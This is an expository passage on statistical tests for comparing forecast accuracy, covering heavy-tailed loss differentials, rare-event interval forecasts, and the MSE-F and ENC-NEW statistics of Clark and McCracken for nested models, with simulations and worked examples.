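The normal approximation also requires d to have a finite variance, and financial data may violate this. Economists describe extreme values with a tail index κ, where the probability that a variable exceeds a large number x in absolute value is roughly proportional to x^−κ. The variance is infinite if κ is below 2, and there is no finite mean if κ is below 1. Squaring a variable halves its index, so a forecast error with an index of 3 has a finite variance, but its square has an index of 1.5 and an infinite variance.

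*Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen, 2026) proves that when κ is between 1 and 2, the statistic converges to a non-normal distribution that may be lopsided. The lopsided case makes the p-value misleading. Suppose d has a true mean of zero but its extreme values are mostly positive. A typical sample contains none of the largest values, so its mean is below zero and its standard deviation is too small, and the test wrongly finds a significant advantage for forecast 1.

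In their simulations, with 1,000 observations and extremes equally likely in both directions, the test rejected a true null 5 to 8 per cent of the time. When nine in ten extremes had the same sign, the rejection rate was 18 per cent for κ = 1.5 and 71 per cent for κ = 1.1. Even with 100,000 observations, the rates were still 16 and 71 per cent.

They recommend subsampling. The researcher calculates a similar statistic, without autocovariances, for the full record and for every block of about 1.5√P consecutive periods, and takes the critical values from the distribution of the block statistics. For 1,000 observations, that means 954 overlapping blocks of 47. This reduced the error rate for κ = 1.5 from 18 to 8 per cent. For κ = 1.1 the rate was still 50 per cent, falling to 15 per cent with 100,000 observations. With 40 quarterly forecasts, each block would contain only nine quarters, so the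 method is mainly suited to long financial series.

They used 6,333 daily returns on the Korean won against the dollar to compare ten methods of forecasting the level that returns fall below on 5 per cent of days. Under the standard test, one model of changing volatility was significantly better than all of the other nine methods. With subsampling, they could not reject the hypothesis that simple rolling-window forecasts were as good as any of the more sophisticated ones.

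The null hypothesis of equal expected loss makes no sense when the expected losses are infinite. If stock returns have a tail index of 3, as some economists argue, then volatility measured by summing squared returns has an index of 1.5, and its squared forecast errors have an index of 0.75. Expected squared loss is then infinite, though expected absolute loss is still finite.

### Forecasts of rare events

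A bank may want to compare two sets of interval forecasts, both meant to contain the next day's return 99 per cent of the time. The usual loss, the interval score, is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. The penalty is 2/α times the distance from the outcome to the nearer end of the interval, where α is the intended miss rate, here 0.01.

Suppose interval A has width 4 and interval B has width 5. On a day when both contain the outcome, d is −1, which favours A because it is narrower. If the outcome falls 0.5 outside A but within B, A incurs a penalty of 200 × 0.5 = 100 and d is 99. If this happens on one day in 100, the two forecasts have equal expected loss. But a record of 250 days has an 8 per cent chance of containing no such day. Then d is −1 every day and its estimated variance is zero. In practice the widths vary slightly, so the variance is small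 but positive and the statistic strongly favours A. The test favours B only if there are at least eight such days, which has a probability of 0.4 per cent. Each of these error rates should be 2.5 per cent.

*Comparing tail forecasts* (Coelho, 2026) found the same bias in simulations with two equally good forecasters. With 250 observations and α = 0.01, the test favoured the narrower interval in 12.0 per cent of samples with normal outcomes and 18.6 per cent of samples with heavy-tailed outcomes. The rate was more than double its nominal level whenever the narrower interval had fewer than 25 expected misses, and in some heavy-tailed cases with as many as 63. The effective sample size is the number of misses, so ten thousand days of 99 per cent intervals contain only a little over a hundred useful observations.

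The 1997 correction and a fixed-smoothing test changed these error rates by at most 1.5 percentage points, because they address problems with the variance estimate, whereas these errors come from the skewness of d. A bootstrap-t test does better. The researcher draws periods at random from the record, with replacement, and recalculates the statistic, repeating this hundreds of times to get a distribution that supplies the critical values. If d is autocorrelated, the researcher draws blocks of periods instead. The bootstrap kept the error rate at or below 3.6 per cent in every case except the one with the fewest misses, about four, where it was 6.4 per cent.

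Coelho offers a confidence sequence, whose guarantee does not depend on sample size. It is a running interval for the average difference in score, and it remains valid however often the researcher checks it. It needs two to three times as much data as the Diebold–Mariano test to reach the same power.

The bias matters in practice because regulators commonly judge banks' risk models on 250-day records. Coelho compared six models of extreme losses on seven stock indices at the 97.5 per cent level. In 250-day windows, 73 per cent of the significant results favoured the less cautious model. These results contradicted the models' ranking on all other days in 18.4 per cent of cases, compared with 6.9 per cent for results that favoured the more cautious model.

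### What to check first

A plot of d against time, with its running total underneath, can show several of these problems before any test is run. A steady slope in the running total means a steady advantage, a change of slope suggests a break, and a single large jump means that one period accounts for much of the result. If removing that period reverses the sign of d̄, the p-value from the normal approximation is unreliable. For forecasts of rare events, the researcher should also report the number of misses.

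The next step is to check the autocorrelations of d. If they are still sizeable after lag h−1, the original variance estimator omits too much of the autocorrelation, and a fixed-smoothing test is a better default. If they start near 0.9 and fall slowly in a record of 50 forecasts, no standard version of the test is reliable. Failing to reject a unit root in d is a further warning of persistence, but it doesn't prove that d has a unit root.

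Breaks and persistence are easy to confuse, but they call for opposite remedies. Casini and colleagues give an example with 200 observations in which the first 20 are strongly autocorrelated and the rest only weakly. The true mean is zero throughout, but the two parts happen to average 1.27 and −0.03, and the whole series looks more persistent than either part. If the plot suggests a break, the researcher should calculate the autocorrelations separately on each side. If the autocorrelations are low within each part, adding more lags to the variance estimate will only weaken the test.

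## Why do nested models need a different test?

Researchers usually compare nested models to test the population null, which is that the extra predictors have true coefficients of zero. When that null is true, the Diebold–Mariano statistic is not normally distributed and tends to be negative, even with thousands of well-behaved observations.

Here the small model is forecast 1, so a positive loss differential d favours the large model. The tests are one-sided because, at the true parameter values, the large model cannot have a higher expected MSE than the small one. Clark and McCracken therefore take a lower MSE for the large model as the only alternative. At the 10 per cent level, a researcher who relies on the normal distribution rejects the null when the statistic is above 1.282.

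### A difference that shrinks to nothing

Two models that are not nested, such as one predicting inflation from unemployment and another predicting it from oil prices, may have the same expected MSE but still make different errors each quarter. The difference between their squared errors, d, therefore continues to vary however precisely the researcher estimates the models, and its average behaves like the average of any other noisy series.

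If the large model's extra coefficient c is zero, the large and small models are the same. Both have the error u in every period, so the difference in their squared errors, d, is u² − u² = 0. A researcher observes a nonzero d only because the estimate of c is not exactly zero. As the estimation sample grows, that estimate and d both approach zero, which econometricians call degeneracy.

The simple case from the first section shows how fast this happens. The small model always predicts zero, the large model predicts ĉx, and u has variance 1. If c is zero, the errors are u and u − ĉx, so

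d = u² − (u − ĉx)² = 2uĉx − (ĉx)²

The typical size of ĉx is 1/√R, where R is the number of observations used for estimation, so the standard deviation of d is about 2/√R. This is 0.2 when R is 100 and 0.02 when R is 10,000.

In 1996 Kenneth West proved that t-statistics for comparing forecasts can be approximately normal even when the forecasts come from estimated models. His theorem requires √P times d̄ to have a positive variance in the limit. McCracken (1999), in *Asymptotics for Out of Sample Tests of Causality*, warns that this condition is easy to overlook and shows that nested models violate it. Assumption DM fails in the limit for the same reason.

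As Pitarakis (2020) explains in *A Novel Approach to Predictive Accuracy Testing in Nested Environments*, √P times d̄ and its estimated standard error both converge to zero. The statistic is their ratio, so its limit has the form zero divided by zero. Depending on how fast the two parts shrink, the statistic could converge to zero, grow without bound or settle into some other distribution.

### Why the small model is expected to win

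The other problem is miscentring: under the population null, the expected value of d̄ is negative. A little algebra shows why. Let g be the large model's forecast minus the small model's forecast, which is also e₁ − e₂. Then e₂ = e₁ − g, and

e₁² − e₂² = e₁² − (e₁ − g)² = 2e₁g − g²

Averaging over the P forecasts gives

MSE₁ − MSE₂ = 2c − m

From here on, c is the sample mean of e₁(e₁ − e₂), not the coefficient, and m is the sample mean of (e₁ − e₂)², the mean squared gap between the two forecasts.

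Suppose the small model predicts inflation of 2.5 per cent and the large model, because of a meaningless coefficient, predicts 2.7. If inflation is 3.0, the squared errors are 0.25 for the small model and 0.09 for the large one, so the large model's is lower by 0.16. If inflation is 2.0, they are 0.25 and 0.49, so the large model's is higher by 0.24. When the two outcomes are equally likely, the large model's squared error is higher by 0.04 on average, which is the square of the 0.2 gap between the forecasts. The large model therefore has the higher expected MSE, even though it comes closer half the time.

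Under the population null, c is close to zero on average, because the small model's error is mostly noise that was unpredictable at the forecast date. But m is an average of squares, so it is positive whenever the forecasts differ. The small model is therefore expected to have the lower MSE. If the extra predictors do help predict the outcome, c tends to be positive, and the large model has the lower MSE only if 2c exceeds m.

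The two problems combine in the simple case. Suppose the researcher uses the rolling scheme and makes as many forecasts as there are observations in the window.

| R and P | Standard deviation of d | Standard error of d̄ | Expected d̄ | Expected d̄ / standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.02 | −0.01 | −0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | −0.0001 | −0.5 |

Between 100 and 10,000 observations, the bias and the standard error both shrink by a factor of a hundred, so the statistic's centre stays equally far below zero. With k2 unrelated extra predictors, that centre, shown in the last column, is roughly −½√(k2 × P/R). More forecasts or more extra predictors move it further below zero. For a given number of extra predictors, only a larger R relative to P moves it back towards zero.

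Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, simulated a realistic example. They generated artificial monthly stock returns that were unpredictable, with a population MSE of 18. The small model forecast returns with their average, and the large model added a slow-moving predictor that imitated the ratio of dividends to prices. With rolling windows of R = 120 months and P = 720 forecasts, MSE₁ − MSE₂ averaged −0.24 over 5,000 samples. The mean of m was 0.25 and the mean of 2c was 0.01, so almost all of the small model's advantage came from m. (The simple formula σ²/R would give an m of 18/120 = 0.15. The true figure is probably higher because a slow-moving predictor often strays far from its average in the estimation window.)

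The small model also has the lower MSE in most individual samples. In an earlier paper, *Using Out-of-Sample Mean Squared Prediction Errors to Test the Martingale Difference Hypothesis* (2004), Clark and West simulated monthly exchange rates whose changes were unpredictable. They compared a no-change forecast with a model that estimated a constant and a slope. With R = 120 and P = 144, the no-change forecast had the lower MSE in 90.3 per cent of samples. They conclude that a lower MSE for the small model is not in itself evidence against predictability.

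Real data can also produce a large m. Clark and West forecast US output growth from 1985 to 2004 with an autoregression, then added four past values of an index of economic activity. With rolling windows of 67 quarters, the small model had an MSE of 3.89 and the large model 3.93. These are almost equal, but m was slightly above 1, so 2c must also have been about 1. The index apparently contained useful information, but estimation noise cancelled the benefit. Clark and West's adjusted test removes m from the comparison for this reason.

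Removing m corrects the centring but not the degeneracy. Since c is the average of e₁(e₁ − e₂), it also goes to zero as the forecasts converge. *Direct Multi-Step Forecast based Comparison of Nested Models via an Encompassing Test* (2023) points out that a t-statistic based on c can therefore also become zero divided by zero.

### How rarely the usual test rejects

A statistic centred below zero seldom exceeds 1.282, so a test that uses the normal threshold rejects a true null too rarely. Clark and West measured this in 48 simulation designs for one-step forecasts. The test should have rejected in 10 per cent of samples, but its median rejection rate was 0.8 per cent. These are the rates for the stock-return design:

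| Scheme and R | P = 120 | P = 240 | P = 360 | P = 720 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling, 120 | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Rolling, 240 | 3.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Recursive, 120 | 2.8% | 1.2% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Recursive, 240 | 3.7% | 2.2% | 1.4% | 0.8% |

More forecasts make the test worse, even though they normally improve a large-sample approximation. The recursive scheme does somewhat better because its estimation sample grows, which makes m smaller in later periods.

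Clark and McCracken found the same pattern with other artificial data. Their second design compares an autoregression with two lags to a model that adds two lags of a useless variable. With R = P = 100 under the recursive scheme, the test rejected in 1.4 per cent of samples at the 10 per cent level.

The test can also miss real predictive content. When Clark and West gave the stock-return predictor a true but weak effect and used rolling windows of 120 months, the test rejected in 3.2 per cent of samples with 120 forecasts and 0.1 per cent with 720. A strong effect is easier to detect. In a design based on US output growth, with rolling windows of 80 quarters, the test detected the effect in 54 per cent of samples with 40 forecasts and 96 per cent with 160.

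A non-significant result from this test is therefore very weak evidence against predictive content. A significant result is stronger evidence than its p-value implies, as long as the small model includes enough lags of the target. Clark and McCracken show that too few lags can raise the rejection rate above 10 per cent.

These findings also affect older studies. McCracken notes that Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee used normal tables to compare nested models of advertising and consumption, so their evidence was probably somewhat stronger than they thought. Later researchers bootstrapped their tests because they suspected that their samples were too small for the normal approximation. McCracken's results suggest another reason why the approximation is poor, namely that the limiting distribution isn't normal.

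### MSE-F and its distribution

The remedy is to find the distribution that the statistics actually have under the population null. McCracken did this for two of them. MSE-T is the Diebold–Mariano t-statistic applied to nested models. MSE-F replaces the vanishing standard error with the large model's MSE, which does not vanish:

MSE-F = P × (MSE₁ − MSE₂) / MSE₂

Multiplying by P instead of √P offsets the shrinkage of d. In the simple case with R = P, the standard error of d̄ is 2/R, so P times d̄ has a standard error of about 2 at any sample size.

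The centre of MSE-F follows from estimation error. Each unneeded coefficient adds about σ²/t to the expected squared error of a forecast when the model is estimated on t observations. Under the rolling and fixed schemes, t is always R, so each coefficient adds Pσ²/R over P forecasts. Dividing by σ² and multiplying by the number of extra predictors gives a centre of −k2 × π. Under the recursive scheme, t rises from R to R + P, and the sum of 1/t over that range is approximately ln(1 + π), so the centre is −k2 × ln(1 + π), which is less negative.

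McCracken derived the full distribution for one-step forecasts from models estimated by least squares, with an error variance that does not depend on the predictors. He let R and P grow together, with P/R approaching π. For each extra predictor, the limit of MSE-F under the recursive scheme is

2∫ s⁻¹ W(s) dW(s) − ∫ s⁻² W(s)² ds

Both integrals run from ρ to 1, where ρ = 1/(1 + π) is the share of the sample used for the first estimate. W is a Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a random walk. When a share s of the sample is available, W(s)/s represents the error in the estimated coefficient and dW(s) represents the next shock. The first integral multiplies the two, as 2c does, and has a mean of zero. The second adds up squared estimation errors, as m does.

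McCracken had to simulate this expression to obtain critical values. Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, found a much simpler form. They first used stochastic calculus to show that the two integrals together equal

W(1)² − W(ρ)²/ρ + log ρ

The two squared terms correspond to ordinary significance tests of the extra coefficient, one on the full sample and one on the first R observations. Each has a chi-squared distribution, but they are correlated because the samples overlap. Hansen and Timmermann then rewrote the difference in terms of two independent standard normal variables, Z₁ and Z₂. For each extra predictor, the limit of MSE-F has the same distribution as

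√(1 − ρ) × (Z₁² − Z₂²) + log ρ

The first part is symmetric around zero, so the miscentring comes entirely from the second part, a constant equal to −ln(1 + π). With several extra predictors, we add up independent copies of this expression.

For k2 = 2 the sum has a Laplace distribution, which looks like two exponential curves placed back to back, and we can calculate critical values by hand. Above the centre, the probability that MSE-F exceeds a value x is

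½ exp( −(x − centre) / (2√(1 − ρ)) )

Take π = 0.4. Then ρ = 1/1.4 = 0.714, the centre is 2 × log 0.714 = −0.67, and 2√(1 − ρ) = 1.07. Setting the probability to 0.10 gives

x = −0.67 + 1.07 × ln 5 = 1.05

McCracken's simulated critical value for this case is 1.029, and the small difference is consistent with simulation error.

Clark and McCracken used that critical value in a study of whether unemployment helps predict changes in US inflation. They had R = 115 quarters for the first estimate and P = 46 forecasts, with two lags of the change in unemployment as the extra predictors. The large model's MSE was 0.412, against 0.420 for the small model. MSE-F was 0.839, below the critical value of 1.029, so they could not reject the population null at the 10 per cent level. The Laplace formula gives a p-value of about 0.12. MSE-T was 0.099, for which normal tables would give a p-value of 0.46.

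The same formula shows how the test changes as the evaluation period becomes longer relative to the first estimation sample. These figures are for two useless extra predictors under the recursive scheme:

| P/R | Centre of MSE-F | 10% critical value | Chance that the large model has the lower MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.67 | 1.05 | 27% |
| 1 | −1.39 | 0.89 | 19% |
| 2 | −2.20 | 0.43 | 13% |
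| 5 | −3.58 | −0.65 | 7% |

In the last row the critical value is negative, so the test can reject in favour of the large model even when that model has the higher MSE. This is counterintuitive but correct, because if the extra predictors were useless, the large model's MSE would usually be higher still. An MSE that is only slightly higher is therefore evidence that the extra predictors contain information. Critical values for MSE-T can also be negative; McCracken gives −0.25 for ten extra predictors and P = R at the 10 per cent level.

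When the critical value is negative, a model can have a higher RMSE than a random walk and still provide significant evidence against the population null. Meese and Rogoff's argument that no model can be significantly better than a random walk with the lowest RMSE is therefore right only for the forecasts themselves.

With the new critical values, MSE-F has nearly the right size. In Clark and McCracken's simulations with the correct number of lags, it rejected a true null in 9.1 to 11.4 per cent of samples at the 10 per cent level across 24 combinations of design, R and P. However, the distribution is this simple only under McCracken's conditions. If the error variance depends on the predictors, or the forecasts are for several steps ahead, the extra predictors generally receive unequal weights that the researcher must estimate from the data. The closed form also applies only to the recursive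 scheme. McCracken provides separate limits and tables for the rolling and fixed schemes.

### When the normal approximation returns

Normal critical values become valid for MSE-T if P is very small relative to R (π is zero in the limit). The term −½√(k2 × P/R) is then close to zero, which removes the miscentring. The estimated coefficients also hardly change during the evaluation, so the gap between the forecasts depends on the predictors in an almost fixed way. Each value of d is small, but d̄ and its standard error shrink at the same rate, and their ratio is approximately normal. MSE-F is not useful in this case because its centre and spread go to zero.

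In Clark and McCracken's second design with R = 100, MSE-T with the normal critical value rejected in 1.4 per cent of samples for P = 100, 3.3 per cent for P = 40, 5.6 per cent for P = 20 and 8.2 per cent for P = 10. The last figure is close to the intended 10 per cent partly because having so few forecasts causes extra rejections, which offset the miscentring. With the critical value for π = 0.1 instead, MSE-T rejected in 13.9 per cent of samples.

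Clark and West consider the normal approximation adequate only when P, the number of forecasts, is at most about 10% of R, the number of observations used for the first estimate. This is rare in practice. A researcher who uses 100 quarters for the first estimate could evaluate only about ten forecasts. Theorists can also obtain a normal distribution by holding R fixed while P grows, but the hypothesis of equal accuracy then concerns the forecasting methods, not the true coefficients.

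## How is the ENC-NEW statistic built, and how well does it perform?

MSE-F depends on the difference in MSE between the two models, 2c − m, where m penalizes the large model for estimation error. Clark and McCracken built ENC-NEW from c alone. It tests whether the small model's forecast encompasses the large model's, meaning that the large model's forecast adds no useful information.

### Encompassing as a weight

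Suppose a forecaster combines two forecasts, with weight α on forecast 2 and weight 1 − α on forecast 1. The error of the combination is

(1 − α)e₁ + αe₂ = e₁ − α(e₁ − e₂)

Squaring this and averaging over the P forecasts gives

MSE of the combination = MSE₁ − 2αc + α²m

As before, c is the sample mean of e₁(e₁ − e₂) and m is the sample mean of (e₁ − e₂)². The weight on forecast 2 that minimizes the MSE of the combination is c/m. If this weight is zero, the best combination leaves out forecast 2, so forecast 1 encompasses forecast 2.

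Four invented quarters show the arithmetic:

| Quarter | e₁ | e₂ | e₁ − e₂ | e₁(e₁ − e₂) | (e₁ − e₂)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.9 | 0.4 | −0.20 | 0.16 |
| 3 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.1 | −0.6 | −0.30 | 0.36 |
| Mean | | | | c = 0.075 | m = 0.23 |

The best weight on the large model is 0.075/0.23, or about a third. The large model is less accurate than the small one, with an MSE of 0.705 against 0.625. But combining the two forecasts with this weight gives an MSE of 0.60, lower than either model alone, so the small model does not encompass the large one in these four quarters.

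The large model has the lower MSE only when 2c exceeds m, meaning the best weight is above one half. The small model fails to encompass it whenever the best weight is above zero, which is a much weaker condition.

The one-coefficient case from the first section shows why the lower bar suits the population null. Let β be the true coefficient (c now has another meaning), with v and σ² again the variances of the predictor and the noise. The expected value of c is β²v whatever the estimation sample size R, so it is zero if β is zero. The expected value of m is about β²v + σ²/R. Estimation error therefore inflates m but does not bias c. With σ² = 1 and β²v = 0.01, the ratio of the two expected values is 1/3 for R = 50, 1/2 for R = 100 and 2/3 for R = 200. At R = 50 the large model is the worse forecasting method, but its forecasts should still get a third of the weight.

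### Three statistics built on c

To test whether c is significantly above zero, a researcher can divide the mean of e₁(e₁ − e₂) by its standard error, as the Diebold–Mariano test does with d. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed this t-statistic in 1998, and Clark and McCracken call it ENC-T. Neil Ericsson had proposed a similar statistic in 1992. He regressed e₁ on e₁ − e₂, which gives an estimated slope of c/m, and used the slope's ordinary t-statistic. Clark and McCracken call this version ENC-REG. The two statistics differ only in how they estimate the variance of c, and they have the same large-sample distribution under the population null.

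Both share the degeneracy of MSE-T, because c and its standard error go to zero together under the population null. Clark and McCracken suspected that dividing by a vanishing quantity would harm the tests in small samples. Their new statistic divides by the large model's MSE instead:

ENC-NEW = P × c / MSE₂

For the four quarters above, this is 4 × 0.075/0.705 = 0.43. The scaling is the same as in MSE-F and works for the same reason. The choice of which model's MSE to divide by hardly matters, since Clark and McCracken obtained very similar size and power when they used the small model's MSE.

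### The limit and what it assumes

For each extra predictor, ENC-NEW under the recursive scheme converges to

∫ s⁻¹ W(s) dW(s)

where s runs from 1/(1 + π) to 1. The same integral, doubled, is the first part of the limit of MSE-F. It adds up the products of the current error in the estimated coefficient and the next shock to the target, and these average zero. ENC-NEW therefore has none of the downward bias that m gives to MSE-F. With several extra predictors, we add up independent copies.

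The spread also has a simple form. For each extra predictor, the limit has a variance of ln(1 + π), the quantity that also sets the centre of MSE-F, so its standard deviation with k2 predictors is √(k2 × ln(1 + π)). Nothing else about the data enters, so one table of critical values can serve every application that meets the assumptions:

- The researcher estimates two linear models by least squares and judges the forecasts by squared loss. If the estimation minimized one kind of loss and the evaluation used another, the limit would depend on the process that generated the data.
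- The forecasts are one step ahead. A later paper by Clark and McCracken shows that for longer horizons the distribution depends on the parameters of that process.
- The past does not help to predict the errors. This fails if, for instance, both models omit a lag that matters.
- The error variance is the same in every period and does not depend on the predictors.
- The variables have short memory, which is why researchers usually replace a wandering series such as the inflation rate by its quarterly change.

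R and P must also grow at the same rate. If P becomes negligible relative to R, ENC-NEW and MSE-F converge to zero, while ENC-T, ENC-REG and MSE-T become normally distributed.

### Critical values

The formula for the limit has no convenient table of probabilities, so Clark and McCracken simulated it. They generated 5,000 draws for each case, with random walks of 10,000 steps in place of Brownian motion. These are some of the critical values for the recursive scheme, at the 10 per cent level and, in brackets, the 5 per cent level:

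| k2 | π = 0.1 | π = 0.4 | π = 1 | π = 2 | π = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.335 (0.520) | 0.685 (1.079) | 0.984 (1.584) | 1.280 (2.085) | 1.609 (2.685) |
| 2 | 0.524 (0.766) | 1.019 (1.481) | 1.471 (2.234) | 1.914 (2.889) | 2.428 (3.627) |
| 3 | 0.686 (0.940) | 1.285 (1.865) | 1.905 (2.709) | 2.366 (3.564) | 3.132 (4.384) |
| 4 | 0.776 (1.060) | 1.528 (2.181) | 2.169 (3.007) | 2.727 (3.894) | 3.513 (4.957) |

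The ENC-NEW values rise from left to right, whereas the MSE-F values for two extra predictors fall and eventually turn negative. The distributions of both statistics widen as π increases, but only that of MSE-F also shifts downwards. The values are based on 5,000 draws, so the second decimal place is uncertain. A researcher can interpolate for a P/R ratio that falls between two columns.

Rolling windows require different critical values. Because the estimation sample no longer grows, the variance for each extra predictor is π instead of ln(1 + π), and the standard deviation of the limit becomes √(k2 × π). For one extra predictor and π = 2, that is 1.41 under the rolling scheme and 1.05 under the recursive scheme. The recursive critical values are therefore too low for rolling forecasts and produce too many false rejections, especially when P is large relative to R. Clark and McCracken put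 the tables for the rolling and fixed schemes, along with more values of k2 and π, in an appendix that was not published with the article but was made available through the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. Under the fixed scheme, ENC-T and ENC-REG have normal distributions for every π, so no special table is necessary.

Like MSE-F, the test is one-sided. Useful predictors make c positive, so only a large positive ENC-NEW counts against the population null. A result below the critical value, even a very negative one, is not evidence that the small model is significantly better. In *Clark-McCracken test*, a discussion on the forum of the econometrics program RATS, a user asked whether he could infer that his small model was significantly better. Over 14 quarters from 2008 to 2011, it had an MSE of 26.9, compared with 43.3 for his large model, which had four extra predictors. ENC-NEW was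 0.358, below the 10 per cent critical value of 0.990, and the best weight on the large model in a combined forecast works out at 6 per cent.

Todd Clark replied that the tests only reject the small model in favour of the large one. If the models are equally accurate in population, he explained, the small model must be true, and a forecaster should use it. He also wrote that a failure to reject implies that the small model is true. That is too strong, because with 14 forecasts the test could easily miss a useful predictor.

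### Does unemployment help predict inflation?

In Clark and McCracken's study of unemployment and inflation, the MSEs were 0.420 and 0.412, and MSE-F did not reject the population null. The target was the change in core consumer price inflation, the small model was an autoregression with two lags, and the 46 forecasts ran from 1987 to the third quarter of 1998. The encompassing tests gave a different answer:

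| Test | Statistic | 10% critical value, from theory | 10% critical value, simulated for these data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE-F | 0.839 | 1.029 | 1.110 |
| MSE-T | 0.099 | 0.614 | 0.701 |
| ENC-NEW | 5.186 | 1.019 | 1.079 |
| ENC-REG | 1.698 | 1.086 | 1.139 |
| ENC-T | 1.112 | 1.086 | 1.178 |

ENC-NEW is five times its critical value, although the two MSEs differ by only 2 per cent. We can see why by working backwards from the published statistics. Since ENC-NEW is P × c/MSE₂,

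c = 5.186 × 0.412/46 ≈ 0.046

In the same way, the value of MSE-F gives a difference in MSE of 0.839 × 0.412/46 ≈ 0.0075. That difference is 2c − m, so

m = 2 × 0.046 − 0.0075 ≈ 0.085

The unemployment figures brought a benefit of 2c, or about 0.093, but the wider spread between the forecasts offset 0.085 of it. MSE-F depends on the small remainder, while ENC-NEW depends on c. The best weight on the large model is 0.046/0.085, or 54 per cent, which is far from zero but only just above one half. A combination with that weight would have had an MSE of about 0.395, 6 per cent below the small model's, but a forecaster could have known the weight only with hindsight.

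The evidence is weaker than the value of 5.186 suggests. ENC-T barely exceeds its theoretical critical value and falls short of the critical value that Clark and McCracken simulated. They ran the simulation on artificial data generated from the estimated model with the effect of unemployment set to zero. The variance of inflation also changed a great deal. The small model's errors had a variance of 2.67 in the first 115 quarters, but its MSE in the forecast period was only 0.42.

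This matters because the coefficients were estimated mostly from the noisy years, so they were less precise than the calm years would imply. If unemployment varied about as much in both periods, the standard deviation of ENC-NEW under the population null would be about √(2.67/0.41), or 2.5, times the one used for the table. The critical values would then be near 2.6 at the 10 per cent level and 3.8 at the 5 per cent level. The simulation kept the variance constant, so its critical values don't account for this either.

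ENC-NEW still exceeds these higher thresholds. Clark and McCracken also used an F-test on the whole sample to test whether the unemployment coefficients are zero, and obtained 8.1 against a critical value of 2.3. They reasonably concluded that unemployment probably has some predictive value, but warned that both models failed tests for stable coefficients.

### Rejecting with a higher MSE

ENC-NEW can also reject the population null when the large model has the higher MSE. *Replicating Clark & McCracken (2001)*, a tutorial for the R package forecastdom, gives an example. Despite its title, the tutorial reverses the original exercise and uses monthly data, forecasting US unemployment first from its own lags and then with the same number of inflation lags added. The first estimate uses 120 months, and the recursive forecasts run to August 1997. The last column below is calculated from the tutorial's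 figures in the same way as before.

| Lags of each variable | Large model's MSE relative to the small model's | ENC-NEW | Best weight on the large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% lower | 13.9 | 84% |
| 3 | 2.2% lower | 11.4 | 78% |
| 6 | 1.8% lower | 14.8 | 65% |
| 12 | 2.5% higher | 21.0 | 42% |

ENC-NEW is largest in the last row, where the large model forecasts worst. Part of the increase reflects the number of extra predictors, since the limiting distribution's standard deviation is about 4.1 for k2 = 12, compared with 1.2 for k2 = 1. Even so, the statistic of 21.0 is five standard deviations above zero. Lagged inflation evidently contains information about unemployment, but estimating twelve more coefficients reduces accuracy by more than that information improves it. The tutorial states that the large model has the lower MSE at every lag length, but its table contradicts this.

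### Size and power in simulations

Clark and McCracken evaluated the tests on artificial data from two designs. In the first, the target y depends on its own previous value and on b times the previous value of x, plus noise. In the second, y depends on two of its own past values, and x depends on past values of y. The population null is true when b is zero, and x has a little predictive content when b is 0.1 or 0.2. In the first design, b = 0.1 lowers the MSE at the true parameter values by about 1.3 per cent. They used twelve combinations of R and P, with R from 50 to 200 and P from 10 to 250, and gave both models the correct number of lags.

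With b = 0, ENC-NEW rejected in 9.9 to 12.3 per cent of samples at the 10 per cent level. The rate in each design was highest with ten forecasts. ENC-T was less reliable in short evaluations, rejecting in 15.1 per cent of samples with ten forecasts in the first design. The results were essentially unchanged when the errors had somewhat heavier tails than the normal distribution.

To compare power fairly, Clark and McCracken reset each test's threshold so that it rejected a true null in exactly 10 per cent of samples. These are the rejection rates in the second design with R = 100:

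| Test | b = 0.1, P = 40 | b = 0.2, P = 10 | b = 0.2, P = 40 | b = 0.2, P = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENC-NEW | 26.4% | 40.8% | 64.2% | 96.6% |
| ENC-REG | 22.8% | 26.6% | 52.7% | 95.5% |
| ENC-T | 22.3% | 24.2% | 51.3% | 95.3% |
| MSE-F | 22.8% | 34.0% | 50.6% | 88.8% |
| MSE-T | 19.2% | 19.5% | 38.7% | 87.2% |
| Full-sample F-test | 31.0% | 66.3% | 76.6% | 97.6% |

ENC-NEW is the most powerful of the out-of-sample tests in every column. Its advantage over ENC-T is large with ten forecasts but almost disappears with 200. In a few cases with R = 50 and P = 250, ENC-T had more power by about one percentage point. The full-sample test is more powerful than ENC-NEW because it uses all R + P observations to estimate the effect of x. None of the tests reliably detects a weak effect in a sample of ordinary length. With b = 0.1 and 40 forecasts, ENC-NEW fails to detect it in nearly three-quarters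 of samples.

The advantage over the t-statistics probably comes from the denominator. ENC-REG is approximately √P × c divided by √(m × MSE), so ENC-NEW is roughly ENC-REG multiplied by √(P × m/MSE). When a predictor is useful, its estimated coefficient is usually far from zero, which makes m large. A large m lowers ENC-REG by raising its standard error, but has no such effect on ENC-NEW. In the inflation example the multiplier is about 3.1, which accounts for the difference between the ENC-REG value of 1.698 and the ENC-NEW value of 5.186. The drawback is that m can also be large for reasons unrelated to predictive content, such as noisy estimation years followed by calm ones.

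Other simulations mostly agree. In *Comparing forecast accuracy*, Busetti and Marcucci (2013) compared a range of tests on nested dynamic regressions and found that ENC-NEW had the highest power after the same adjustment for size. It rejected a true null slightly too often when there were few forecasts or when both models were partly misspecified. Highly persistent predictors reduced the power of all the tests but hardly affected their size. In an earlier version with the same title, Busetti, Marcucci and Veronese (2009) also found that the power advantage shrinks as the number of forecasts grows and for forecasts several steps ahead. In those cases, they found an ordinary encompassing test with normal critical values relatively more attractive.

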